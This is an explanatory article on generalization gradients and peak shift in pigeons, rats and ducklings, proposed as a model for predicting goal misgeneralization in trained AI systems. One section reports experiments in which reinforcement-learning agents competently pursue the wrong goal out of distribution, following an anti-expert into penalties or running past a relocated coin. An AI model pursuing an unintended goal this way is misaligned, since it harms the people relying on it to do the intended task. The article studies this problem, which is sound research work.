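# Generalization gradients and peak shift as models of how trained behavior extends beyond its training conditions

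## What are generalization gradients, peak shift and goal misgeneralization?

In the psychology of learning, generalization is an animal's tendency to respond to stimuli it was not trained on because they resemble one it was trained on. Psychologists measure it by plotting the strength of the response against the stimulus, which gives a curve called a generalization gradient. Peak shift is a distortion of that curve. After an animal learns to respond to one stimulus and not to a similar one, it responds most strongly to a stimulus it did not encounter in training. In machine learning, goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In all of these cases, a learner encounters something its training did not cover, so the curves drawn for animals might help predict goal misgeneralization in machines.

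### A pigeon and a colored key

A hungry pigeon stands in a small chamber with a disk on the wall, called a key, that can light up in different colors. When the key is green, say at a wavelength of 550 nanometers, a peck sometimes gives the bird brief access to grain. The grain is the reward, which here means only an event that makes the behavior before it more frequent. The green light is the S+, the stimulus that is present when responses are rewarded. Experimenters often make food available at unpredictable intervals, perhaps once a minute on average, and the bird then pecks at a steady rate.

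To find out how the bird treats other colors, the experimenter stops the food, shows a series of different lights and counts the pecks at each. This is an extinction test (extinction is the fading of a response that is no longer rewarded). Rewarding the bird during the test would train it on the new colors and spoil the measurement. Because the food came unpredictably in training, the bird is used to waiting and is slow to give up. The textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* explains that extinction then takes long enough to yield a reasonable number of responses to many stimuli. The chapter also notes a small flaw in the method, which is that the bird may be learning during the test that the new colors bring no food.

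The generalization gradient is the plot of those counts. Klein, in *Stimulus Control Of Behavior*, defines it as the relation between the strength of the response and the degree of change in the original stimulus. For this pigeon, the curve peaks at 550 nanometers and falls smoothly and about equally on both sides. A low, wide curve means that the bird generalizes a great deal, while a steep, narrow one means that it pecks mostly at the trained color and its close neighbors.

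A second pigeon sees two lights in alternation. Pecking at the 550-nanometer light (the S+) brings food, as before, but pecking at the 560-nanometer light (the S−), a slightly yellower green, brings nothing. Through this procedure, called discrimination training, the bird learns to peck at the S+ and largely leave the S− alone. Staddon's textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes a classic example in which red and green lights alternated every 60 seconds.

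An extinction test on this second bird typically gives a different curve. The curve is compressed on the side toward 560, and its peak has moved the other way, perhaps to 540, a color that has never earned the bird food. This displacement of the peak from the S+, in the direction away from the S−, is called peak shift, and Hanson's pigeons showed it in 1959. Beyond the new peak, responding falls again. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, interpret that decline as a sign that the animal still judges by physical similarity, with a learned bias toward exaggerated versions of the S+.

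In people, by contrast, Lee and Livesey note that accuracy in comparable tasks tends to rise all the way to the end of the range, where the stimuli least resemble the trained ones. Someone who has worked out that "category 1 is darker" finds the darkest stimulus easiest to classify. The same training can therefore produce a gradient that peaks and then falls in one learner and one that keeps rising in another, and nobody can tell which from the trained stimuli alone.

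### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable multipliers, called weights. It takes in numbers that encode an image or text and produces other numbers. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next.

Gradient descent is the usual way to set the weights. The developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, which is large when the output is far from what they want. For each batch of training examples, a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times. The "gradient" is the list of slopes used in each step, one for each weight, and is unrelated to the pigeon's generalization gradient.

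Training on one input can generalize to others because they run through the same weights. In a toy network, the output might be the sum of the weights of whatever features are present. If one training step on an example with features A and B raises both weights by 0.1, the output for that example rises by 0.2. The output for an input with features B and C, which the network has never received, rises by 0.1 because that input shares B with the trained example. The output for an input with C and D doesn't change because it shares neither feature.

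Developers use gradient descent in several settings. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand well-handled customer complaints. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in some environment, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely, without an example answer to copy. Developers can also train a model on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. This training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

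### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the inputs a system was trained on. The phrase comes from statistics, where one treats the training examples as draws from a probability distribution. Systems do badly on out-of-distribution inputs for various reasons. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separates two of these reasons well.

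The agent in that experiment moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape and must visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses some for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to do well by following it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent lost its competence, getting stuck near the edge of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully past the obstacles but followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next. It kept following as the penalties accumulated, even though its observations included its past rewards. The reward had been correct throughout training, but following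 the expert had always coincided with the intended goal.

The anti-expert case is an example of goal misgeneralization, which can do more harm than incompetence. Shah and colleagues observe that an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored far below zero.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent in the video game CoinRun that ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. They say an agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if, out of distribution, it earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward R′. To test for this, they compare the probability of the agent's path τ under a mixture of goal-seeking policies, p_agt(τ),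 with its probability under a mixture of policies with no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a grid world small enough for the calculation, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that got lost after the researchers moved its starting point. The definition therefore sorts these cases correctly, at least in a small environment. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger ones.

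Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system, including a language model that receives only a prompt with a few examples. They also require that the system be able to carry out the intended task in the new conditions, in the sense that a little tuning would quickly bring out the ability. If the system lacks that ability, they count the failure as one of capability. They use "goal" to describe behavior, so the network need not represent the goal internally or want anything. This version is easier to apply to language models, but it relies on a notion of capability that Shah and colleagues call provisional. Both definitions fit the short form used from here on: competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

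This can happen even after faultless training because, as Shah and colleagues explain, two settings of the weights can score equally well on the training data and still produce different behavior elsewhere. Which setting the learner reaches depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the weights, and partly on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others. A generalization gradient shows such biases. Training a pigeon with light at 550 nanometers doesn't determine how it should respond at 540, yet its responses at 540 are orderly enough to plot.

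### The proposed comparison

The comparison takes the terms of the pigeon experiment and pairs each with something in the training of a network.

| Pigeon experiment | Training of a network |
|---|---|
| S+: the color at which pecking brings food | Trained input: one on which training rewarded a behavior |
| S−: the color at which pecking brings nothing | Penalized input: one on which training discouraged the same behavior |
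| Test stimulus: another color, shown without food | New input, given with the weights held fixed |
| Response strength: number of pecks | Frequency of the behavior over repeated trials |

Suppose developers fine-tune an assistant to refuse requests for help with burglary and to answer people who have locked themselves out of their own homes. Refusing is the behavior, the burglary requests are the S+, and the lockout requests are the S−. The test stimuli are requests outside the training set, ordered from harmless to flagrant.

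If the comparison holds, it should predict two things. The first is the direction of error. Refusals should be most frequent for requests somewhat more flagrant than any in the training set, shifted away from the innocent lockouts. The second, which matters more to a developer, is how quickly refusals become less frequent as requests get further from the trained ones, and whether they become less frequent at all. A network that resembles the pigeon would start to refuse less often once a request became strange enough, however harmful it was, while one that had learned a rule, as people tend to, would keep refusing to the end of the range.

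Some of the pairings in the table are looser than they look. Responding to the pigeon's S− merely goes unrewarded, while a training penalty actively pushes a behavior down. Preference pairs fit awkwardly because they contrast two answers to the same prompt, whereas S+ and S− are two situations in which the animal may give the same response. Distance is even harder to carry over, because requests have no ready-made scale like wavelength. Even for simple stimuli, the physical scale can mislead. *Attention & Categorization* mentions that two notes an octave apart sound more alike to people than notes that are closer in frequency. Anyone who wants to draw a gradient for a language model must first choose a measure of similarity, and a measure picked after seeing the results could make almost any curve look smooth. Moving from behavior to goals is a further step, because a gradient gives the frequency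 of one response, while the agent that followed the anti-expert made a long series of different movements that only together amounted to following.

The comparison is worth trying because the animal findings hold so widely. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found much the same patterns across senses and kinds of behavior, for inherited reactions as well as learned ones. They suggest that general properties of nervous mechanisms may be responsible. If so, an artificial network, in which inputs also share weights, could plausibly show the patterns too. However, their review complicates the prediction about shape. They find that the gradient peaks near the familiar stimuli along a range where stimulation is only rearranged, such as hue, but that responding often keeps rising along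 an intensity dimension such as loudness. Whether "more flagrant" is a range like hue or one like loudness is far from clear.

There are also reasons for doubt. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) compare generalization in people and AI systems and report that neural networks use both similarity and rules, but that their internal representations probably differ from human ones. For example, a network may recognize cows by the green background that usually appears with them in photographs. For that network, an empty meadow is closer to the training photographs than a cow on a beach is, so a gradient based on the experimenter's idea of cow-likeness would mispredict the network's responses.

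The comparison is therefore a hypothesis to be tested. Its prediction about direction would be wrong if, after training on both rewarded and penalized inputs, the behavior were still strongest at the rewarded input or on the side toward the penalized one. Its prediction about shape would be wrong if the frequency of the behavior did not vary regularly with any measure of distance between inputs chosen in advance.

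## How does responding fall off as a stimulus departs from the trained one?

Early in the twentieth century, Ivan Pavlov found that dogs trained to salivate at one sound also salivated at others, especially similar ones, such as those close in pitch. Shepard (1987), which proposed a universal law of generalization, recounts this finding and adds that no method yielded reliable gradients until the middle of the century. It singles out an experiment that Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published in 1956.

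### Guttman and Kalish's pigeons

Guttman and Kalish trained four groups of pigeons to peck a lit key. Each group saw a single color, at 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers. Food came at unpredictable intervals averaging one minute (a variable-interval schedule). They then tested the birds in extinction, meaning without food. They showed every bird 11 wavelengths for 30 seconds each and repeated the set 12 times in different random orders, which took more than an hour.

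The birds pecked most at their own training wavelength and progressively less at wavelengths further from it. Because the birds kept pecking for so long, Guttman and Kalish could draw gradients for individual birds, which matters because group averages can be misleading. If each bird pecked at full rate up to some cut-off wavelength and not at all beyond it, and the cut-offs differed from bird to bird, the group average would slope down smoothly even though no single bird's pecking rate did. The method became standard, and in 1981 Honig and Urcuioli's *The Legacy of Guttman and Kalish* reviewed the 25 years of research that had followed from it.

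Guttman and Kalish found that their gradients had much the same form wherever in the spectrum the training color lay. They had been testing the intuitive idea that animals generalize between stimuli to the extent that they have trouble telling them apart. Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the time, measured the distance between two stimuli in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes an animal can detect. Pigeons detect small changes of wavelength better in some parts of the spectrum than in others. If a pigeon needs a change of 2 nanometers in one region and 6 in another, its gradient should be three times as wide in the second. Guttman and Kalish compared their gradients with the measurements of pigeon color vision then available and found no such relation.

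The result suggests that the pigeon can tell a 560-nanometer light from a 550-nanometer one and pecks anyway, because a similar light might also bring food. It is harder to explain if generalization is confusion between the two lights. Discrimination training also supports the first explanation, since a pigeon that gets food only at 550 nanometers soon learns not to peck at 560.

The negative finding has not held up entirely. Later experimenters trained pigeons at wavelengths from 480 to 645 nanometers, adjusting the brightness of the lights to the pigeon's eye, and found that gradient slopes differed consistently between regions of the spectrum. They related these differences to newer measurements of how well pigeons discriminate wavelengths. Brighter lights also gave steeper gradients.

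The shape of a single gradient is also hard to interpret. *Avian Visual Cognition*, an online textbook, points out that Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, after training at 550 nanometers, treated 560 nanometers as more similar to the training wavelength than 540 nanometers, although both are 10 nanometers away. Equal changes in wavelength are evidently not equal to the pigeon. If we can stretch and shrink parts of the horizontal axis to allow for this, we can turn any falling curve into any other, so the gradient's "true shape" is indeterminate.

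Roger Shepard found a way around this in 1965 by comparing gradients from birds that Guttman and Kalish had trained at different colors. Gradients with different centers all ran rather flat near 570 nanometers, as if the wavelengths there looked much alike to the birds. Shepard therefore compressed the axis in that region and adjusted it elsewhere until the gradients agreed in shape. Any single gradient can be reshaped by rescaling its axis, so the important finding was that one rescaled axis worked for several gradients at once. It also suggests where Guttman and Kalish's test may have gone wrong. Each gradient covers a wide band of the spectrum, so comparing whole gradients mixes regions where the birds distinguish wavelengths finely with regions where they do so coarsely.

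### Rearranging stimulation or adding to it

All of these gradients concern hue. A change in hue rearranges stimulation, shifting activity from some receptors in the eye to others while the total stays roughly constant. The peaked curves fit the contrast that Ghirlanda and Enquist drew in their review between rearrangement dimensions like this one and intensity dimensions, where gradients are often monotonic (rising or falling across the whole range). Ghirlanda and Enquist also reported that the peak response along rearrangement dimensions is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus, whereas along intensity dimensions some unfamiliar stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than the trained one.

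Why should the two differ? An earlier model by Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, traces the difference to the receptors. It represents a stimulus as a list of activities, one number between 0 and 1 for each receptor. The relatedness of two stimuli a and b is then their overlap, found by multiplying the two activities in each receptor and adding up the products:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

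In a hypothetical example, the trained stimulus activates three receptors at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Its overlap with itself is 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.72. Moving the strong activity to the first receptor gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The total activity is the same, but the overlap with the trained stimulus drops to 0.36. Raising the trained stimulus's activity by a quarter at every receptor gives 0.25, 1.0 and 0.25, and this more intense stimulus has an overlap of 0.90 with the trained one, higher than the trained stimulus's overlap with itself.

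No measure of distance can give this result, because nothing is closer to a stimulus than the stimulus itself. The model makes the connection explicit with the identity

a·b = ½(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − d²),

where ‖a‖ is the intensity of a, and d is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. If intensity stays fixed, overlap depends only on distance, and responding should fall off in every direction. If intensity varies, overlap can grow even as distance grows. Any theory that makes response strength depend on distance alone will therefore go wrong along dimensions such as loudness.

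Depending on the training, responding can also increase as a stimulus gets weaker. In an experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, one group of rats learned to respond to noise at 78 decibels and not at 87, and another group learned the reverse. In both groups, responding rose from the S− toward the S+ and kept rising beyond it, so the rats whose S− was the louder noise responded more to quieter sounds. The model accounts for this by subtracting the overlap with the S− from the overlap with the S+, so training determines the direction in which responding rises, and it rises steadily because of the kind of dimension.

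Generalization gradients for size seem to resemble those for loudness more than those for hue. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* describes rats trained to approach a panel of a certain length. In tests with other panels, they spent more time near longer ones than near shorter ones, and they responded significantly more strongly to a panel twice the trained length than to the trained panel.

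Unlearned reactions show similar slopes. Male grayling butterflies made more pursuit flights toward female dummies the darker the dummies were, and herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two gray egg dummies. These findings connect intensity gradients with what ethologists call supernormal stimuli. The gulls did not reliably prefer a fully white dummy to darker ones, though, so even unlearned responses can stop increasing with intensity. Ghirlanda and Enquist attribute such exceptions to the many other experiences, inherited or learned, that influence a real animal.

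### Shepard's exponential law

Shepard wanted a single formula for gradients of all kinds, once someone had measured distance in the right way. The right way, for him, was distance in a "psychological space", a map on which similar stimuli lie close together. A procedure called multidimensional scaling produces such a map from behavior. The researcher collects similarity ratings, or counts how often subjects mix up each pair of stimuli, and a computer then moves points around until the distances between them match the data as well as possible. Shepard's law holds that the probability of generalizing from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance d between their points:

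g(d) = e^(−kd)

The constant k sets how steeply responding falls. Each unit of distance cuts the response by the same proportion, so the curve drops most sharply next to the trained stimulus and then flattens.

Shepard also offered a reason why the curve should have this form, starting from evolution. In a passage that *Concept Formation* quotes, he observes that an object that matters for survival is never one of a kind. It belongs to a class, such as a species of edible berry, and the class occupies a region of the animal's psychological space, which he calls the consequential region. Suppose a bird eats a berry of a certain color and finds it good. It now knows that the region includes that color, but not where the region's edges are. A new berry is good if it lies in the same region.

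Take the simplest case, a single dimension on which the region is a stretch of length s. If the stretch lies at random over the first berry, the chance that it also covers a second berry at distance d is (s − d)/s, provided that s is larger than d. Otherwise the chance is zero. A bird that knew the length would therefore have a gradient with straight sides. Since it doesn't, it must average over all possible lengths. Each length counts in proportion to its prior probability p(s), and also in proportion to s itself, because a long stretch is more likely than a short one to have covered the first berry at all. The average comes to

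g(d) = ∫ₔ^∞ p(s)(s − d) ds ÷ ∫₀^∞ p(s) s ds,

where the upper integral starts at s = d. Now suppose that the bird has an idea of the average length of such regions and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The distribution that does this, known as the maximum-entropy distribution, is p(s) = ke^(−ks). Putting it into the formula gives exactly g(d) = e^(−kd). If regions are 20 units long on average, k is 1/20, and the bird should expect a berry 10 units away to be good with a probability of 0.61. At 40 units the probability is 0.14.

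In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan report that any reasonable choice of prior probabilities for the sizes gives an approximately exponential curve. On this theory, an animal generalizes by making a sensible guess about an unknown class, so it would still generalize with perfect eyesight. That fits the idea that Guttman and Kalish's pigeons were not simply confusing their colors.

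Shepard found the exponential form in data on geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colors, and the color data came from pigeons as well as people. Most of this evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) used stimuli much closer to ordinary experience, with 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. Earlier researchers had collected 214,200 judgments of how similar pairs of these pictures were. Marjieh and colleagues added 390,819 judgments of generalization from 2,406 people, who answered questions such as how likely one animal was to have a certain enzyme if another had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so participants could not use knowledge of biology to answer.

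They placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space and fitted a slightly more flexible exponential, g(x) = ae^(−bx) + c. The fitted curve correlated with the data at 0.96 on average, after a correction for noise in the ratings. It fit the similarity judgments better than a straight line in all three categories. In the plots, it also overlapped substantially with a quadratic curve and with a much more flexible one, so the data support a steep drop followed by flattening more strongly than the exact formula.

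A study of language gives the exponential formula less support. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), participants developed shared descriptions for abstract figures called tangrams over repeated interactions, then described figures they had not yet discussed. Their earlier descriptions carried over more to new figures that looked more like the old ones. A quadratic curve fit the decline in carryover best, an exponential somewhat less well, and a straight line worst. The study attributes the weaker exponential fit to the greater ambiguity of abstract pictures.

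Ghirlanda and Enquist complain that a psychological space is derived from the same kind of behavior it is then supposed to explain, which would make the law partly circular. The usual form of multidimensional scaling assumes that similarity falls with distance, but it doesn't assume the shape of the curve, so an exponential is not guaranteed. The objection is stronger when the goal is to predict responses to a stimulus that has not yet been placed in the space. The spaces can differ even between closely related tasks. In Marjieh and colleagues' data, similarity and generalization judgments correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables.

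Some things, such as sentences, do not fit on a map of this kind. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, therefore restate the law without a map. They measure the distance between two items by how much information it takes to turn a representation of one into a representation of the other. This measure covers almost anything that can be described, but there is no general procedure for calculating it exactly, so researchers have to approximate it.

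### A pointed peak or a rounded one

Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude in their review that Gaussian curves describe gradients better than exponentials do along rearrangement dimensions such as hue, the dimension with which this research began. A Gaussian is a bell curve, e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. Its top is rounded, so a small step away from the trained stimulus hardly changes responding, whereas an exponential comes to a point and drops at once.

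The exponential and Gaussian curves also differ far from the peak. If both fall to half their height at 10 nanometers from the peak, then at 30 nanometers the exponential is still at about 12 percent of its maximum, while the Gaussian is at 0.2 percent. For a pigeon, this is the difference between some pecks and practically none. Estimates of how often a trained behavior occurs in very unfamiliar conditions can therefore differ by a factor of more than 60, depending on which curve is used.

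Defenders of the exponential reply that it rarely appears in its pure form in experiments, partly because perception is noisy. A bird doesn't perceive a given wavelength the same way each time, so its average response to a light mixes the responses to slightly different perceived colors. If an exponential gradient drops by 39 percent with every 5 nanometers, and a bird is equally likely to perceive a light correctly, 5 nanometers too low or 5 nanometers too high, its average response declines by only 11 percent over the first 5 nanometers from the trained color and by 39 percent over the next 5. Errors at the peak can only lower the response, so they round off the peak but leave the flanks steep. The measured gradient then looks much like a bell curve.

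Repeated testing is another reason. Shepard's derivation applies to a learner generalizing from one rewarded stimulus, but each further encounter provides information about where the region ends. Shepard and Kannappan simulated this with a row of 20 possible stimuli. Training on stimulus 10 alone gave an exponential gradient. After further training on other stimuli, presenting stimulus 9 without reward made the curve drop sharply at that point. When they presented all 20 stimuli and rewarded only a compact block of them, the pointed peak became a plateau, with the response approaching 1 throughout the block and 0 outside it.

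The pigeons in Guttman and Kalish's extinction test had ample opportunity for this kind of learning, since each saw every color 12 times without food. Because even the S+ went unrewarded during the test, it is hard to say exactly how this learning would alter the curve. *Attention & Categorization* describes an alternative design that tests each group of animals with just one new stimulus and compares the groups. This keeps the test stimuli from affecting one another, but it requires many more animals and doesn't produce gradients for individuals.

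The reply is plausible, but it makes the exponential law hard to refute, because rounded gradients no longer count against the law if noise can explain any of them. A fair test would need to measure the noise separately, for instance from how often the same animal confuses neighboring colors, and then check whether it is large enough to cause the rounding. Marjieh and colleagues' large study doesn't settle the matter because it didn't include a Gaussian among the curves it compared. Both sides accept that responding declines smoothly with distance along dimensions such as hue, but they still dispute the exact formula.

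### What makes a gradient steep?

Neither formula predicts how steep a particular gradient will be, because the constants k and σ must be estimated from the data. The same physical difference can greatly change one animal's responding and have no effect on another's. Psychologists argued for decades about what produces the slope.

Hull thought the generalization gradient was a basic product of reward. In his account, rewarding a response to one stimulus also strengthens the tendency to respond to its neighbors, by an amount that shrinks with distance, so a gradient should exist as soon as responding can be measured. Lashley and Wade rejected this in 1946. They argued that an animal trained with a single color has not yet learned that color matters, and that if it responds to other colors, it is disregarding the difference. In their view, a slope appears only after the animal has experienced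 differences along that dimension, so an animal without such experience should have a flat gradient.

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons produced peaked gradients even though they had never had to choose between colors in the experiment. This seems to support Hull, but the birds had grown up seeing colors, and learning to peck at a bright disk rather than the wall around it had also taught them something about lights.

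Rearing birds without any variety of color should give a cleaner test. In 1962 Peterson reported on ducklings raised under sodium lamps, whose yellow light is almost entirely at 589 nanometers. After training at 589 nanometers, they responded about equally to all wavelengths, whereas ducklings raised in ordinary light showed a peaked gradient. Lashley and Wade would have predicted the flat gradient, but later experiments with birds raised in the same kind of light found sloping ones.

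A further experiment with ducklings makes it unlikely that birds must learn how colors are ordered. Some ducklings grew up under sodium light and others under white light. All then received food at 589 nanometers but not at a second wavelength, which was 570 for some and 610 for the rest. The birds trained against 570 later responded most at 600, and those trained against 610 responded most at 580. The sodium-reared birds showed the same shift, although they had seen only yellow light before training. They must have had some inborn basis for placing an unfamiliar color on one side of yellow or the other. Lashley and Wade could still answer that the single comparison between colors these birds got during training was enough.

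Jenkins and Harrison used sound instead. A tone fills the whole chamber, so a pigeon can peck at a key without paying attention to the tone. In their 1960 experiment, one group of pigeons earned food for pecking while a 1,000-hertz tone played continuously. A second group had discrimination training, in which pecking brought food only when the tone was on. Both groups then took an extinction test with tones from 300 to 3,500 hertz, and with silence.

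The pigeons that had always heard the tone gave nearly flat gradients. Tones more than an octave away from the trained one drew about as many pecks as the trained one, and so did silence. The birds trained with tone and silence gave steep gradients with a peak around 1,000 hertz, even though they had never had to tell one pitch from another. In 1962 Jenkins and Harrison reported that the gradient became much narrower still when pigeons had to tell an S+ of 1,000 hertz from an S− of 950.

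Pigeons that can learn to separate 950 from 1,000 hertz can hear the difference between 1,000 and 3,500, so poor hearing cannot explain the flat gradients. Too little reward cannot explain them either, since the tone was present every time the birds were fed. The experiment therefore appears to support Lashley and Wade, because a tone that was always present predicted nothing and the birds had no reason to use it.

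Rudolph and Van Houten (1977), in *Auditory stimulus control in pigeons*, complicated this conclusion. They too trained pigeons with a 1,000-hertz tone that stayed on while the birds worked, but one group pecked at a lit key and the other worked in total darkness. The birds with the lit key gave rather shallow gradients, much as Jenkins and Harrison's had. The birds in the dark gave steeper ones, without any training that contrasted the tone with silence or another pitch. So the tone could gain control without such training when the birds had no light to rely on instead.

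This is an example of cue competition, in which cues presented together share control over behavior and one can keep another from being learned. The result counts against the strong form of Lashley and Wade's claim, because a slope appeared without discrimination training. It also counts against the idea that reward automatically produces a gradient around every stimulus present, because the lit key suppressed most of the slope for the tone. If networks resemble pigeons in this respect, predicting a behavior's gradient will require knowing which inputs it was rewarded on, what else those inputs contained, and which part of them the network learned to use.

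How responding falls off also depends on the learner's history. Pigeons already trained to discriminate other stimuli could show control by wavelength after only four minutes of training at 555 nanometers. Thalmann and Schulz report that practice makes people's mental representations of individual stimuli more precise, so two stimuli a fixed physical distance apart seem less alike afterward.

Shepard and Kannappan obtained a related effect in their simulation by letting the network's internal representation change along with its responses. They taught it ten responses in succession, rewarding each only for stimuli 10 to 14. They then trained a new response on stimulus 10 alone. Its gradient looked like the original exponential, but dropped more sharply at the boundaries of the previously rewarded range because earlier training had stretched the representational space there. This stretching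 had taken far longer than learning the responses.

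## How does discrimination training move the strongest response?

Every pigeon in Hanson's 1959 experiment learned to peck for food at a green light of 550 nanometers, the S+. A control group trained only with this light. Four other groups, 24 birds in all, also saw a second light, the S−, which never brought food. The S− was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometers, depending on the group, so it was always on the yellow side of the S+. Hanson then gave the birds an extinction test with 13 lights.

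Gray (1970), in *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*, reports that 21 of the 24 birds with an S− showed a peak shift. The average gradient peaked at 540 nanometers in each of the four groups, compared with 550 nanometers for the control gradient, and it fell more steeply on the side of the S−.

### How far the peak moved and how high it rose

Hanson took his predictions from a theory Kenneth Spence published in 1937, in which a tendency to respond spreads from the S+ and a tendency to hold back spreads from the S−. One prediction was that the peak would move further when the S− was closer to the S+. Hanson believed his results supported this. Gray disagrees, because the average peak was at 540 nanometers whether the S− was 5 or 40 nanometers from the S+.

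They may have been looking at different features of the curves. A measured peak can only fall on a light the experimenter shows, and Hanson apparently showed nothing between 540 and 550 nanometers. True peaks at 537 and 543 would both have appeared at 540. The average wavelength of a bird's pecks is more sensitive, because it changes whenever some pecking moves from one side of the curve to the other.

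Hanson also expected the peak to be lower when the S− was closer to the S+, because the tendency not to peck would then spread more strongly to the S+. The results did not confirm this, and discrimination training can even raise the peak. *Stimulus Control and Performance* plots a higher peak for the group with an S− of 570 nanometers than for the control group. The birds in that group pecked more at 540 nanometers, which had never brought them food, than the control birds did at 550 nanometers, the wavelength they had been rewarded for pecking.

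The chapter attributes the extra height to behavioral contrast, an effect that George Reynolds described in 1961. Reynolds's pigeons could at first earn food at both a red light and a green one. When he stopped the food at one light, the birds pecked less at that light and more at the other, although food came no more often at the other light than before. Contrast seems to depend more on the loss of food than on the drop in pecking. In a related experiment, pigeons got food at one light for going six seconds without a peck. They stopped pecking at that light almost completely but did not peck more at the other one. *Stimulus Control and Performance* adds that contrast and peak shift can each occur without the other, so the rise in the curve cannot by itself explain why the peak moves.

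An animal can produce a high response count by responding faster or by spending more of its time responding. In *Generalization and Decision Theory*, Collins examined the timing of individual responses and found that the pattern typical of the S+ occurred more often at the shifted peak, without becoming faster. The animal therefore does what it learned to do at the S+ more often, which fits the comparison with networks.

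The lowest point of the curve can also move. If a bird still sometimes pecks at the S−, for instance early in training, it may peck least at a color beyond the S−, on the side away from the S+. Psychologists call this a negative peak shift. It is harder to observe than an ordinary peak shift because well-trained birds hardly peck at the S−, which leaves little room for a lower rate.

### What kind of S− moves the peak?

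An unrewarded stimulus (S−) doesn't move the peak if it differs from the S+ on a dimension other than the one being tested. For example, if the S+ is a green key and the S− is an unlit one, the hue gradient stays centered on the S+. *When time matters*, a study of human learning, used one S− on each side of the S+. No shift was expected because the two should pull the peak in opposite directions, and Ng and colleagues had earlier found no shift in people trained this way.

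The S+ and S− also have to be presented one at a time, but not too far apart in time. Gray cites a 1962 experiment in which Werner Honig showed pigeons both stimuli at once, and the peak did not move. According to *Stimulus Control and Performance*, an animal that gets an hour of the S+ each day for several days, and then an hour of the S− each day for several more, learns to respond to one and not the other, but shows neither contrast nor a peak shift. Hanson's birds received the same two kinds of training in alternation.

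Herbert Terrace found in 1964 that even when the stimuli alternate, peak shift can depend on how pigeons learn the discrimination. Pigeons normally peck at the S− many times before they stop. To avoid these errors, Terrace gave some birds training with the S+ alone, then introduced the S− for only two seconds at a time and gradually lengthened its appearances. These birds made few or no pecks at the S−. With an S+ of 580 nanometers and an S− of 540, they showed no peak shift, while pigeons that learned with errors did.

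This result is a problem for predicting generalization from trained performance. By the end of training, both kinds of bird pecked at 580 nanometers and not at 540. An observer who saw only this behavior would have had no reason to expect their gradients to differ.

Terrace suggested that the S− becomes unpleasant to a bird that has pecked at it repeatedly without reward, and that the bird then avoids similar colors. A bird that never made these errors would have no such reason to avoid those colors. *The peak shift in stimulus generalization* (Grusec, 1968) tested this idea by pairing the S− with electric shocks that came regardless of what the bird did. Two groups of pigeons learned the same color discrimination by different methods. The shocks produced a peak shift or enlarged one, much as errors do. They are also closer to a penalty in network training than Hanson's procedure is.

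Other experiments varied food and pecking separately. In 1966, Yarczower and colleagues had pigeons peck about equally often at both lights although the food reward differed between them, and the peak shift disappeared. Two years later they equalized the food and let the pecking rates differ, and the shift appeared. Gray concludes that the frequency of food doesn't matter as long as the animal responds to the two stimuli at different rates. But different rates are not enough, because Terrace's errorless birds showed no peak shift even though their rates differed about as much as possible. Perhaps the peak moves only if the animal has had to hold back a response it was inclined to make, or has some other reason to avoid the S−.

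Discrimination training can move the strongest response even when that response doesn't earn the reward. Pigeons tend to peck at a light that regularly comes with food even if pecking has no effect on the food, a form of learning called autoshaping. In 1992, Weiss and colleagues compared autoshaping with ordinary training, using lights of 528 and 540 nanometers (the abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Generalization peak shift for autoshaped and operant key pecks*). One group got grain by pecking at the S+, while the other got grain from time to time when the S+ was on, whether or not the birds pecked. Training continued until the birds pecked at least ten times as often at the S+ as at the S−.

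In the extinction test, every bird in both groups pecked most at a color beyond the S+. The autoshaped birds made between 24.5 and 64.9 pecks per minute at their peaks, 33 to 80 percent more than at the training stimuli. These increases are large for a hue gradient and are at least a partial exception to the pattern Ghirlanda and Enquist found along rearrangement dimensions.

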